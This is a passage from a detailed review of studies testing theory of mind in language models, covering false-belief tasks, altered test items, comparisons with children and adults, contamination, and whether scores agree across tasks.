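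Some tests also become cruder when they are adapted for language models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) uses four stories from the Sandbox task but replaces its continuous score with a choice between two locations. It also omits the second hint that an examiner gives in the Hinting Task when someone misses the point. Single words can also affect the results. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) renames the moves in rock-paper-scissors J, Q and Z because models are biased in the usual version of the game.

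Models are easier to test repeatedly than children, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new session with no record of the earlier ones.

A simple program can score a single word or letter, but an explanation needs a human rater or a second language model.

### Kosinski's false-belief tasks

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that language models could solve false-belief tasks. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a right answer to one is weak evidence of a model's ability. His paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), therefore used 40 new tasks, half about misleading containers and half about moved objects.

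In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete two sentences, each in a fresh session. The sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag should end with "popcorn". The sentence about what she phones a friend to say she has found should end with "chocolate". A computer checked the first word of nearly every answer.

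A model could get this story right by always assuming that the character is mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three control stories in which Sam has a true belief, because she looks inside the bag, because the label is correct, or because a cousin tells her what is in it. He then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. This made eight stories with two sentences to complete in each, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly.

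GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 75% of the 40 tasks, including 90% of those about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. Two slightly older models, GPT-3.5 and davinci-003, each solved 20%. The smaller and oldest models solved none. Kosinski compared these figures with children's average scores from the meta-analysis of 178 studies and concluded that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds.

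But GPT-4 had to complete all 16 sentences in a task correctly to solve it, a much stricter rule than researchers usually apply to children. A child who answers each question correctly 75% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 1% of the time. A model whose errors are independent must complete about 98% of the sentences correctly to solve 75% of the tasks. The comparison with six-year-olds therefore probably understates GPT-4's performance on these tasks.

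Davinci-003's results show why the strict rule was necessary. The model solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised them in response to reviewers, and 20% once the control stories counted too. Most of its early success therefore didn't depend on keeping track of what the character knew. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend going further and testing other explanations, such as learned associations, as researchers do with animals. Whether GPT-4 succeeded by tracking beliefs, or because the tasks don't require it, is a separate question.

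### Eleven models and 73 children

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested children themselves instead of relying on published averages. In the Netherlands, 37 children aged seven and eight took the Sally story, the ice-cream van story and seven Strange Stories. Another 36, aged nine and ten, took a children's version of the Imposing Memory Test. Eleven models answered the same questions.

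Seven of the models had extra training to follow instructions, and the researchers gave them prompts that closely matched the children's questionnaires. The other four were base models, which only continue a text, so the researchers gave them sentences to complete. Before asking a base model to explain an answer about Sally, they filled in the right answer. Even with this help, no base model reached the children's average across the tests.

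For the Sally, ice-cream and Strange Stories items, the right answer earned one point and the explanation earned up to two. The researchers gave the models three versions of each story: the original, one with new names and objects, and a completely new story about the same idea.

- **Sally story:** Most of the larger models beat the children.
- **Ice-cream van story:** Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stayed ahead of the children, and both fell well below them on the completely new stories.
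- **Strange Stories:** GPT-4 had nearly perfect scores, and new stories made almost no difference to the larger instruction-trained models.
- **Imposing Memory Test:** Nearly all the models did worse than the children. GPT-4 did well throughout, although nobody had published this version of the test before.

van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the Strange Stories suit language models because books and online forums are full of irony, jokes and misunderstandings. They conclude that the ability to interpret non-literal language carries over to new situations. However, a stock explanation can carry over too. One story is about a girl who wants a rabbit for Christmas, gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them. "She doesn't want to hurt her parents' feelings" fits this story and almost any new one about an unwelcome present.

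The children's scores were also surprisingly low. On a scale from zero to one, they averaged 0.45 on the Sally story and 0.225 on the ice-cream story. In the Australian study, every typically developing child older than seven and a half passed a false-belief task. But the Dutch children had to read the story on a screen and type an explanation, and a child who typed only "in her box" scored 0.33. If all 37 had known where Sally would look but had averaged about a third of a point for their explanations, their average score would have been 0.45. A model may therefore have beaten this average because it wrote better explanations than the children, even if it understood Sally no better than they did.

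### A battery with an adult comparison

Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, and to about 50 adults per test. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions. The table compares the models' scores with the adults'.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same (near the maximum) | Same (near the maximum) | Same (near the maximum) |
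| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting Task | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| Faux pas test | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The researchers also wrote new items for every test that was already public. If models had merely memorised the published items, they should have done worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 did worse, and only on the faux pas test, where its scores were already close to zero. This is good evidence against simple memorisation in the Strange Stories and the Hinting Task, where models answer in their own words. The evidence is weaker for false belief and faux pas, because every story in those tests has the same structure and a model could learn the structure instead of the wording.

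The significance tests treat the 15 sessions as 15 test-takers, but the sessions are closer to one person taking the same test 15 times with no memory of earlier attempts. The results therefore show, with little random error, how GPT-4 did on these items in April 2023, but not how language models in general would do.

### Failing to infer or declining to commit

On the faux pas test, the weakest model did better than the adults and the strongest did worse. The researchers scored only the last question, which asks whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The last question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is "no". GPT-4 correctly identified the remark as hurtful to Jill, but answered that the story doesn't make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349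 answers from the two GPT models, only two were that the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might fail to infer what the speaker knew. They might come up with both possibilities but be unable to tell which is more likely. Or they might identify the more likely one but avoid committing to it without proof.

To find out, the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time, and GPT-3.5 improved greatly. This favours the third explanation. But "didn't know" was the right answer for every story, so a model that always chose it would also get a perfect score.

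The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion ten years later. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests she recognises him.

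GPT-4's answers changed with the story's ending, as did those of 900 new human participants. It chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often when the remark suggested recognition. It was unsure in 42 of 90 answers about the neutral ending, which gives little evidence either way, but in only six of 90 after the faux pas. LLaMA2-70B's answers hardly differed between the neutral ending and the one that suggests recognition. It also answered that somebody had said something wrong in every story, even when Amanda only asked about the bar. Its high score on the original test probably came from a tendency to attribute ignorance.

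These experiments are strong evidence that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker probably knew but declined to commit to an answer. They don't show why it declined. Strachan and colleagues suspect the cause is training that discourages models from stating things they can't support, but they didn't compare models with and without that training. GPT-4's original answer is also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. People get the expected answer by assuming that friends don't usually insult each other on purpose.

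### Newer models and wider tests

CogToM is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, with 8,513 multiple-choice items of 46 types in Chinese and English. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models. The oldest, from 2023, got about half the items right, and the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%. Scores on most item types from earlier benchmarks were close to the maximum, and models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language.

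The models did worst on questions about what another person can perceive, with a median of about 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so they were making consistent mistakes. Human annotators agreed on all of these items. However, some items are near copies, because the researchers built the task about how a scene looks from someone else's position by swapping the nouns in five examples. A model that misunderstands one layout will therefore probably get many items wrong.

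Tong and colleagues also arranged some tasks by the age at which children master them. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on a task about whether seeing something leads to knowing it. Children usually master the task about seeing and knowing first, as in the Australian study.

The test's design may have affected the exact scores. Models had to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, and might have done better if they could have worked through the story in writing. GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the items, and the researchers revised or dropped those on which its answers differed from the human annotators'. This could have raised its score, which makes its 62% on the seeing task more striking.

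In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the way an adult tests a child. They started from the Theory of Mind Booklet, a set of illustrated children's stories in which the tester asks questions along the way and responds to the answers. They used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce 591 new stories in this format. People then checked every story and corrected about two thirds of the pictures. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly. The adults in the table are eight volunteers, who each answered questions about 36 stories.

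| Stories answered correctly | Adults | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough, no pictures | 76% | 87% | 93% | 85% |
| Text is enough, pictures added | 81% | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| Picture needed | 52% | 54% | 63% | 57% |

In one of the hardest stories, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts that he would rather have a blue robot. She doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag, because he had assumed she heard him and therefore thought the robots had sold out. Models often answered that Leo thought his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. This answer attributes to Leo something only the reader knows, which is the kind of mistake Quesque and Rossetti's nonmerging criterion concerns.

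Without pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of such stories right and GPT-5.4 got 48%. The adults got 25%, but that is probably only two of eight stories. Some adults also lost points elsewhere because their typed explanations were too short, and the Dutch children may have lost points for the same reason. The table is therefore weak evidence that the models understand people better than adults do.

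When the answer depends on a picture, it is hard to tell whether a model failed at mindreading or misread the picture. One booklet story works like the Director task. A girl asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. GPT-5.4 chose the biggest cookie. It may have ignored the father's viewpoint, or misread the picture and missed that the shelf was out of his sight. On stories about perception that could be answered from the text alone, it got at least 95% right. This conflicts with the idea, based on CogToM, that models are generally poor at working out what other people perceive.

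The grader was another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three candidate graders agreed on about 97% of one model's answers to the text-based stories. For 89 "why" questions on which the candidates disagreed, human experts agreed with Gemini on 82%, with GPT-5.4 on 55% and with Claude Opus 4.7 on 29%. A different grader could therefore have changed the results on explanations, which are the most informative answers.

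On the 28 original booklet stories that don't need a picture, GPT-5.4 got 25 right without pictures and 23 with them. Companies have released stronger models since, so the low scores in particular may be out of date.

### Why an equal score is not an age

Many writers have converted results like these into ages. *Making sense of transformer success* describes GPT-4 as comparable to a seven-year-old. A table in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and GPT-4, its more capable successor, at that of a six- to seven-year-old. GPT-4's age is probably lower in the table because the two figures come from different versions of Kosinski's study.

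The age level assigned to a single model can change just as easily when only the test changes. The March 2023 version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks, like six-year-olds. With the revised tasks and the control stories, the same model solved 5%, far below the average for three-year-olds.

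Even with a fixed test, an age-equivalent score means only that children of that age get the same score on average. Children tend to pass tasks in the same order, so we can use a child's score to guess which tasks she has passed and what she will probably learn next. GPT-5.1's results on hidden emotions and on seeing and knowing suggest that we can't make the same guesses about a model.

Equal scores can also result from different mistakes. A child who gets no points on the faux pas test may think that Lisa meant to be cruel. GPT-4 lost points because it wouldn't rule that out, even though it could recognise that an accident was more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues add that decades of research link people's scores to their social abilities, but that in 2023 it was still unclear what a model's high score correlated with.

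Comparing levels also requires measurement invariance, so each item's starting level must be the same for children and models. Suppose that typing lowers the average child's score by three points out of ten but doesn't affect a model's score. If both score six, the child is the better mindreader, because she would have scored nine without typing. Other differences could also favour the model. Strachan and colleagues suggest that false-belief stories are hard for people because they have to set aside their own view of the world, and that a model with no body or viewpoint may not face this difficulty.

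*Position* (2025) argues against evaluating AI with human tests and concludes that we can't treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's without evidence of invariance. None of the studies above tested for invariance between children and models. Such a test would be difficult because it requires many test-takers of varying ability in each group, and 15 sessions with GPT-4 count as only one test-taker.

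Invariance can fail badly in questionnaires. People who agree with a statement such as "I enjoy parties" tend to disagree with its opposite. For pairs of oppositely worded scales, *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, so models tended to agree with both. This bias matters less for mindreading tests, which have right answers, but it shows that a test can measure one thing in people and mostly something else in models.

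Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding, since even surveys of people often fail to meet it across countries. This is a fair objection to rejecting every comparison, but age-equivalent scores compare levels directly, so unequal starting levels distort them. A failure of invariance would not show that models can't read minds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that a poor fit may mean only that the test doesn't suit the test-taker. Until someone establishes invariance, it is more accurate to report that GPT-4 solved 30 of 40 false-belief tasks, each of which required 16 correct completions, than to give it an age-equivalent score.

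## Altered test items and their controls

A language model that answers a false-belief story correctly may have kept track of what the character knows, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of story and given the usual answer. Researchers try to tell these apart with altered items, which are familiar test items modified to change the correct answer or the route to it. A model that only repeats the usual answer should get the altered version wrong.

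### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories from the first version of Kosinski's study and gave them to the model that had done best in it, a form of GPT-3.5.

Ullman began with the story about Sam and the closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam can now see the popcorn, but the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

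Ullman tried seven other alterations, making eight in total. Four alter the bag story, and four alter a version of the Sally story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

| Alteration | Probability of the usual answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
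| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

We would expect these results from a model that had learned to pick the false belief every time. Kosinski's later control stories guard against this response pattern.

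The model was less consistent than the table suggests. When the sentence about the transparent bag was "She loves eating", the model assigned 58% to "popcorn" and 36% to "chocolate". Ullman at first reported a failure on this wording too, then found that an extra space in the prompt had changed the answer. A result from one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model passes or fails.

Two of the alterations also have flaws. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to believe the bag holds either chocolate or popcorn, so the sentence has no good ending. The story with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is in tension with the call.

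### Why average scores mislead

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply.

The same reasoning applies to mindreading. Suppose a researcher writes ten pairs of stories, each pair having one story with an opaque bag and one with a transparent bag, and compares four ways of answering them.

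| Way of answering | Opaque bag | Transparent bag | Average | Both stories in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go by the label | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always go by the real contents | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Work out what Sam can see | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always answers from the label scores 50% when the test has equal numbers of opaque and transparent bags, although it never takes account of what Sam can see. With nine opaque bags for every transparent one, the same model would score 90%. Its score falls to zero if credit is given only when both stories in a pair are answered correctly.

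Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's examples into a 183-item test. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the standard stories about moved objects. It got 83% right when someone had told the character about the move, and 69% right when the question was about the other person in the story. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. Guessing would have produced some correct answers, so GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer that is correct in the standard stories.

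An earlier GPT model, davinci-002, scored 67% with transparent containers and 71% with objects on top. Each figure is based on only a few stories, but a fall to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Shapira and colleagues suggest that later training to be helpful led models to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that no longer matters. They also note that people seldom write down the obvious, so models may learn to expect surprising stories, in which the character is wrong.

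Shapira and colleagues also counted how often a model got every question about a story right. By this stricter measure, GPT-4's score fell from 75% of questions to 57% of stories. The score of Flan-T5-xxl, a smaller model, fell from 60% to 17%.

### Right for the wrong reasons

According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, a test can make a model look better or worse at mindreading than it is, because the model can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to mindreading ability.

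A model can give right answers for the wrong reasons if its training data contain the test items or close copies, a problem called contamination. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that this criticism has been made of the study in which GPT-4 matched or beat adults on several tests, although that study also used newly written items. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because most companies keep their training data secret. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. They also found that models tended to score best on the oldest datasets. Models may have had more chances to train on those, or researchers may write harder tests as models improve.

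Hu and colleagues describe a related problem that they call "training away". After a researcher publishes a failure, the company trains its model on that example, and the model then gets it right. They compare this to a machine that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a list. Engineers add the missing answers as people find them, so the machine makes fewer mistakes without ever learning to multiply. A correct answer about a transparent bag of popcorn is therefore weaker evidence of mindreading now than it was in 2023.

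Researchers can rely on new items only the first time they send them to a company's model, because the company may then train on them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend openly available models, which stay fixed once released. The items must still be newer than the model, since an open model may have been trained on older ones.

Models can also take shortcuts on items they have never seen. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would expose this shortcut.

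Few researchers look for such patterns in their finished tests. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies that measured mindreading in language models. Nearly all had checked for problems that a person would notice, such as confusing questions, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine could exploit. The studies that found models above human level had all not checked for these patterns.

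This apparently damning pattern comes from only 16 studies. Six ran such a check on their finished items, and five others reported scores above human level, including one for which Soubki and Rambow had to guess how people would do. If checking and high scores were unrelated, there would still be about a 6% chance that no study fell into both groups. The survey also counts the study by Strachan and colleagues among those without a check, although that study's follow-up experiments revealed LLaMA2-70B's tendency to attribute ignorance.

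To back up the survey, Soubki and Rambow trained three small, old language models on part of a dataset and tested them on the rest. On BigToM and SimpleToM, where large models had scored very high, the small models got between 93% and 100% right. On two datasets where large models had scored below people, the small models got between 49% and 66%. Such small models are unlikely to have learned to read minds from a few thousand examples, so BigToM and SimpleToM probably contain simple regularities that the models could use.

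But only the small models had been trained on these datasets, so the experiment shows that the datasets contain a learnable pattern but doesn't show whether the large models used it. Some regularities are also legitimate to use. A model could get many items right by applying the simple rule "people who haven't seen something don't know about it", which is part of mindreading.

### Wrong for the wrong reasons

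Ullman called the alterations trivial but did not test people on them. Strachan and colleagues later gave adapted versions to both people and models. As Hu and colleagues point out, people also did worse on the altered stories than on the standard ones, though models did significantly worse than people.

Part of a model's drop in score on altered items may come from the items being harder or less clear. This also counts against Shapira and colleagues' proposed rule that a model that fails even one mindreading task doesn't have theory of mind in general. The same rule would exclude many people who plainly understand each other. A fairer measure is how much more models' scores drop than people's on the same items.

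Altered stories are harder partly because they make auxiliary demands. To answer the transparent bag item correctly, a model has to combine what it knows about minds with what it knows about transparent materials. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it, an inference people make without thinking. Keller and Eisenmann add that many of the errors disappear when the prompt spells out such implications. They attribute the errors more to gaps in models' knowledge of the world, which models have learned about only through text, than to failures to represent beliefs.

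That conclusion depends on which link is missing. Knowing that people can see through clear plastic is knowledge of the physical world, whereas understanding that someone who sees popcorn knows it is popcorn is part of mindreading. Children usually grasp this connection between seeing and knowing before they pass false-belief tasks. A prompt can also give away too much. If it includes the fact that Sam recognises the popcorn, her belief is all but stated and the model only has to repeat it.

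The wording of an item can also mislead. In a live test, nobody would mention that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a closed bag. Hu and colleagues argue that in a written story, such a sentence suggests the writer had a reason to include it, perhaps that Sam has only the label to go on. They give an example from Shapira and colleagues' test, in which a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The right answer is that she believes the drive holds audio, but the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused.

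Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list what each item demands besides mindreading, add control conditions for those demands, and test people on the items instead of assuming near-perfect scores. For the transparent bag, researchers could add a control question about what Sam can see. If a model answers "popcorn" to that question but still answers that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, its error is in inferring her belief from what she sees. Hu and colleagues accept a stricter standard for products that could hurt people, because the reason a model misjudged someone matters little to the user.

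### Asking models to work step by step

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested whether models cope better with altered items when they track the character's belief sentence by sentence. They wrote seven basic scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five taken from Ullman and five new. With 16 versions of every story, this made 1,088 questions. Six open models from 2023 and 2024 answered both directly and after first writing down what the character believed at each sentence.

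The table gives the average accuracy of the six models on the false-belief questions. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Kind of story | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67% | 90% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% |
| Question about another character | 72% | 77% |
| Object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| Character relies on a past pattern | 51% | 52% |
| Character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
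| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| Character infers the contents from someone's feelings | 38% | 26% |
| A known trickster gives information | 36% | 61% |
| Character can't understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 33% | 24% |

The models had the most trouble when they had to work out what the character could perceive, or what the character could conclude from a clue. Extra length doesn't explain the drops in scores, because adding irrelevant details didn't change the average. The models also don't simply repeat the usual answer regardless of the question, since they did well when the question was about another character.

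Some of these stories are hard in themselves. In one, Esther has told her parents that truffles are the only sweets she likes. She receives a closed gift box, feels small pieces rattling, and reads on the card that her parents are sure she will like it. The right answer is that she expects truffles, though the box holds liquorice. Nickel and colleagues have no results from people, so we don't know how many readers would make this inference.

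When models worked step by step, their accuracy rose a lot on the unaltered stories and those about tricksters, but fell on four kinds of altered story. It also fell on many control questions, including questions about what was really in the container. Writing out a character's beliefs first may have made models less able to answer questions about the facts.

Nickel and colleagues also wrote out the correct belief after every sentence of a story, so they could check the models' reasoning. Correct reasoning correlated moderately with correct answers (0.31 to 0.58). They take this as a sign that models mostly fail because they get a reasoning step wrong. Easy stories would also produce some of this correlation, because models tend to get both the reasoning and the answer right on them.

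The study has too few questions to rank individual models. Each model answered at most about 14 false-belief questions of each kind, so one answer moves a score by seven percentage points or more. Llama 3 shows the clearest drop. When answering directly, it got every unaltered question right, but only 43% of those with transparent containers and 20% of those with "on".

### What reasoning models still get wrong

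Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, because researchers can't control the format of that reasoning. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of these models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, as well as Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. All did almost perfectly on the Sally story and the Strange Stories.

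Models could have seen Ullman's published items in training, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. Each of the seven kinds of alteration had two questions. An answer earned half marks if it came close, or if the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table gives the share of available points earned.

| Alteration | Claude, reasoning off | Claude, reasoning on | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
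|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent labelled container | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character can't read the label | 75% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Friend reveals the contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the label | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Object moved "on", not "in" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
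| Character told about the move | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reasoning models have thus overcome most of the failures with misleading labels, but not those on the two kinds of item in which a character should see where an object now is. Claude earned 71% of the points overall with reasoning on and 50% with it off, a difference of six half marks. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models reach answers they could already have found, and doesn't give them a new kind of mindreading. The result about Jake fits that view, though 14 questions are too few to establish it.

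De Haan and colleagues suggest that the two remaining failures occur because readers have to picture the scene, which is easy for people but not for models. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the same models passed the item with the transparent labelled container. The wording may matter, since Ullman's bag story also says that you can see what is inside, while the cat story mentions only glass and transparent plastic. If the new items follow the same pattern, models may do well when the text says that people can see in, and fail when the models have to infer it.

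Claude's summary of its reasoning suggests another cause. In one of the "on" stories, Lin moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It appears to have recognised the kind of story and missed the detail that makes this one different. The question is also not entirely clear, because Adu may head for the chest before noticing the flower on the suitcase. Nobody has reported how people do on these new items, and a low human score would make the zero scores much less informative. Companies have since released stronger models.

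De Haan and colleagues reprint older results that show why true beliefs need testing as much as false ones. The results are from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of stories like Sally's in which some characters are mistaken and others are not. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63% to almost 100%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 66% to 29%. Its overall average stayed at 64%. More reasoning mostly made the model more likely to conclude that a character was mistaken. The larger o1 model didn't get worse in this way, but even at high effort it answered only 49% of the true-belief questions correctly, compared with 97% of the false-belief questions.

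## Whether models' results agree across tasks and carry over into action

If a model gets false-belief stories right because it keeps track of what characters know, it should also do well on other tests that require this, and it should use what it has worked out when it acts. A high score on one test does not guarantee that the model will do either.

People's scores on different mindreading tests agree only weakly. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) therefore proposed giving models a battery of tests, with human results for comparison, and checking whether scores agree across tests in both models and people. Sean Trott, Pamela Rivière and Cameron Jones addressed this question in a 2026 workshop paper, *Do different theory of mind tasks for LLMs measure the same thing?* *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the point that agreement between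 tasks needs its own evidence, and provides some from 54 models.

### What a correlation across models means

To correlate two tests across models, researchers treat each model as one test-taker, so the three or eleven models in the earlier comparisons with people are too few. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize research that relies on a few closed models, and use 41 openly available ones.

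Even with many models, a correlation between two tests is harder to interpret than it is in people, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), although the correlation among models of the same size would be zero. Age has the same effect in samples of children.

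Samples of models often cover a wide range of sizes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of models with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56, and another in which it was 0.73. The adults in whom Warnell and Redcay found almost no agreement between mindreading tests differed from each other far less. So if mindreading tests correlate more strongly in models than in people, that won't show that mindreading is more of a single ability in models.

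Models also come in families, because a company often releases several versions trained in similar ways on similar data. If one version misreads a question, the others probably will too. Hou and colleagues' 54 models belong to 23 families, so they provide less information than 54 unrelated models would. A correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.53 with 54 unrelated models, but from −0.13 to 0.63 with 23, and would then no longer be significant. The width of the correct interval for 54 models in 23 families is somewhere between these two.

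*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined whether models' scores on common-sense tests predict how they do on other tasks. No correlation remained significant after controls for model size, model family and scores on benchmarks that don't test common sense. There were few models for so many controls, so the analysis could have missed a real link. Controlling for scores on the other benchmarks may also remove real differences in common sense, much as controlling for language can remove real differences in children's mindreading.

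### CogBattery's two mindreading tests

Hou and colleagues turned 13 psychological tests into text and gave them to models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The tests cover working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). The two mindreading tests fall under social reasoning. One uses the false-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study, and the other asks questions with up to seven layers of thoughts about thoughts. The human results come from earlier studies, which used the same written items for these two tests.

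| False-belief test: share of answers correct | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in which the character is mistaken | 98% | 77% |
| Stories in which the character is right | 99% | 89% |
| Check questions | 67% | 30% |

The models' low scores on the check questions make their other answers hard to interpret. But people also got a third of these questions wrong, so the questions may be unclear.

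On the other test, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points per extra layer in people and by only 0.4 in models. Hou and colleagues don't interpret the smaller drop as a strength of the models, because models did better on mental-state questions than on control questions at some levels and worse at others.

The models' average score ranged from 78% to 88% depending on small changes in how the researchers presented the false-belief stories, and the number of models that got all 14 main questions right ranged from 16 to 34 out of 54. Of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, only two scored below the human average. The test therefore has a ceiling effect for large models, and any correlation with another test will mostly reflect the difference between models large enough to pass and models too small to pass.

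### Why the groups did not help prediction

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. This sum, called the first component, captured 39% of the variation in the models' scores on the 13 tests. It correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, so size accounts for about 64% of the variation in the component. When the researchers removed the effect of size from every test, the first component still captured 27%. Models therefore differ in some general way that size doesn't explain, perhaps in the quality of their training.

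They then tested whether the five groups add anything to this general dimension. For each test, they predicted the scores of one family of models in two ways, using only relationships learned from the other families. For example, the first prediction of a family's false-belief scores used the general dimension of the other 12 tests, and the second also used the family's score on the other social reasoning test. If the two tests share a mindreading ability, the extra score should improve the prediction. Holding out whole families matters because otherwise the predictions could draw on the scores of closely related models.

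Across all the tests, adding the groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%. There are 600,600 ways to sort 13 tests into groups of these sizes, and 14.6% of them did at least as well as the psychologists' groups, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

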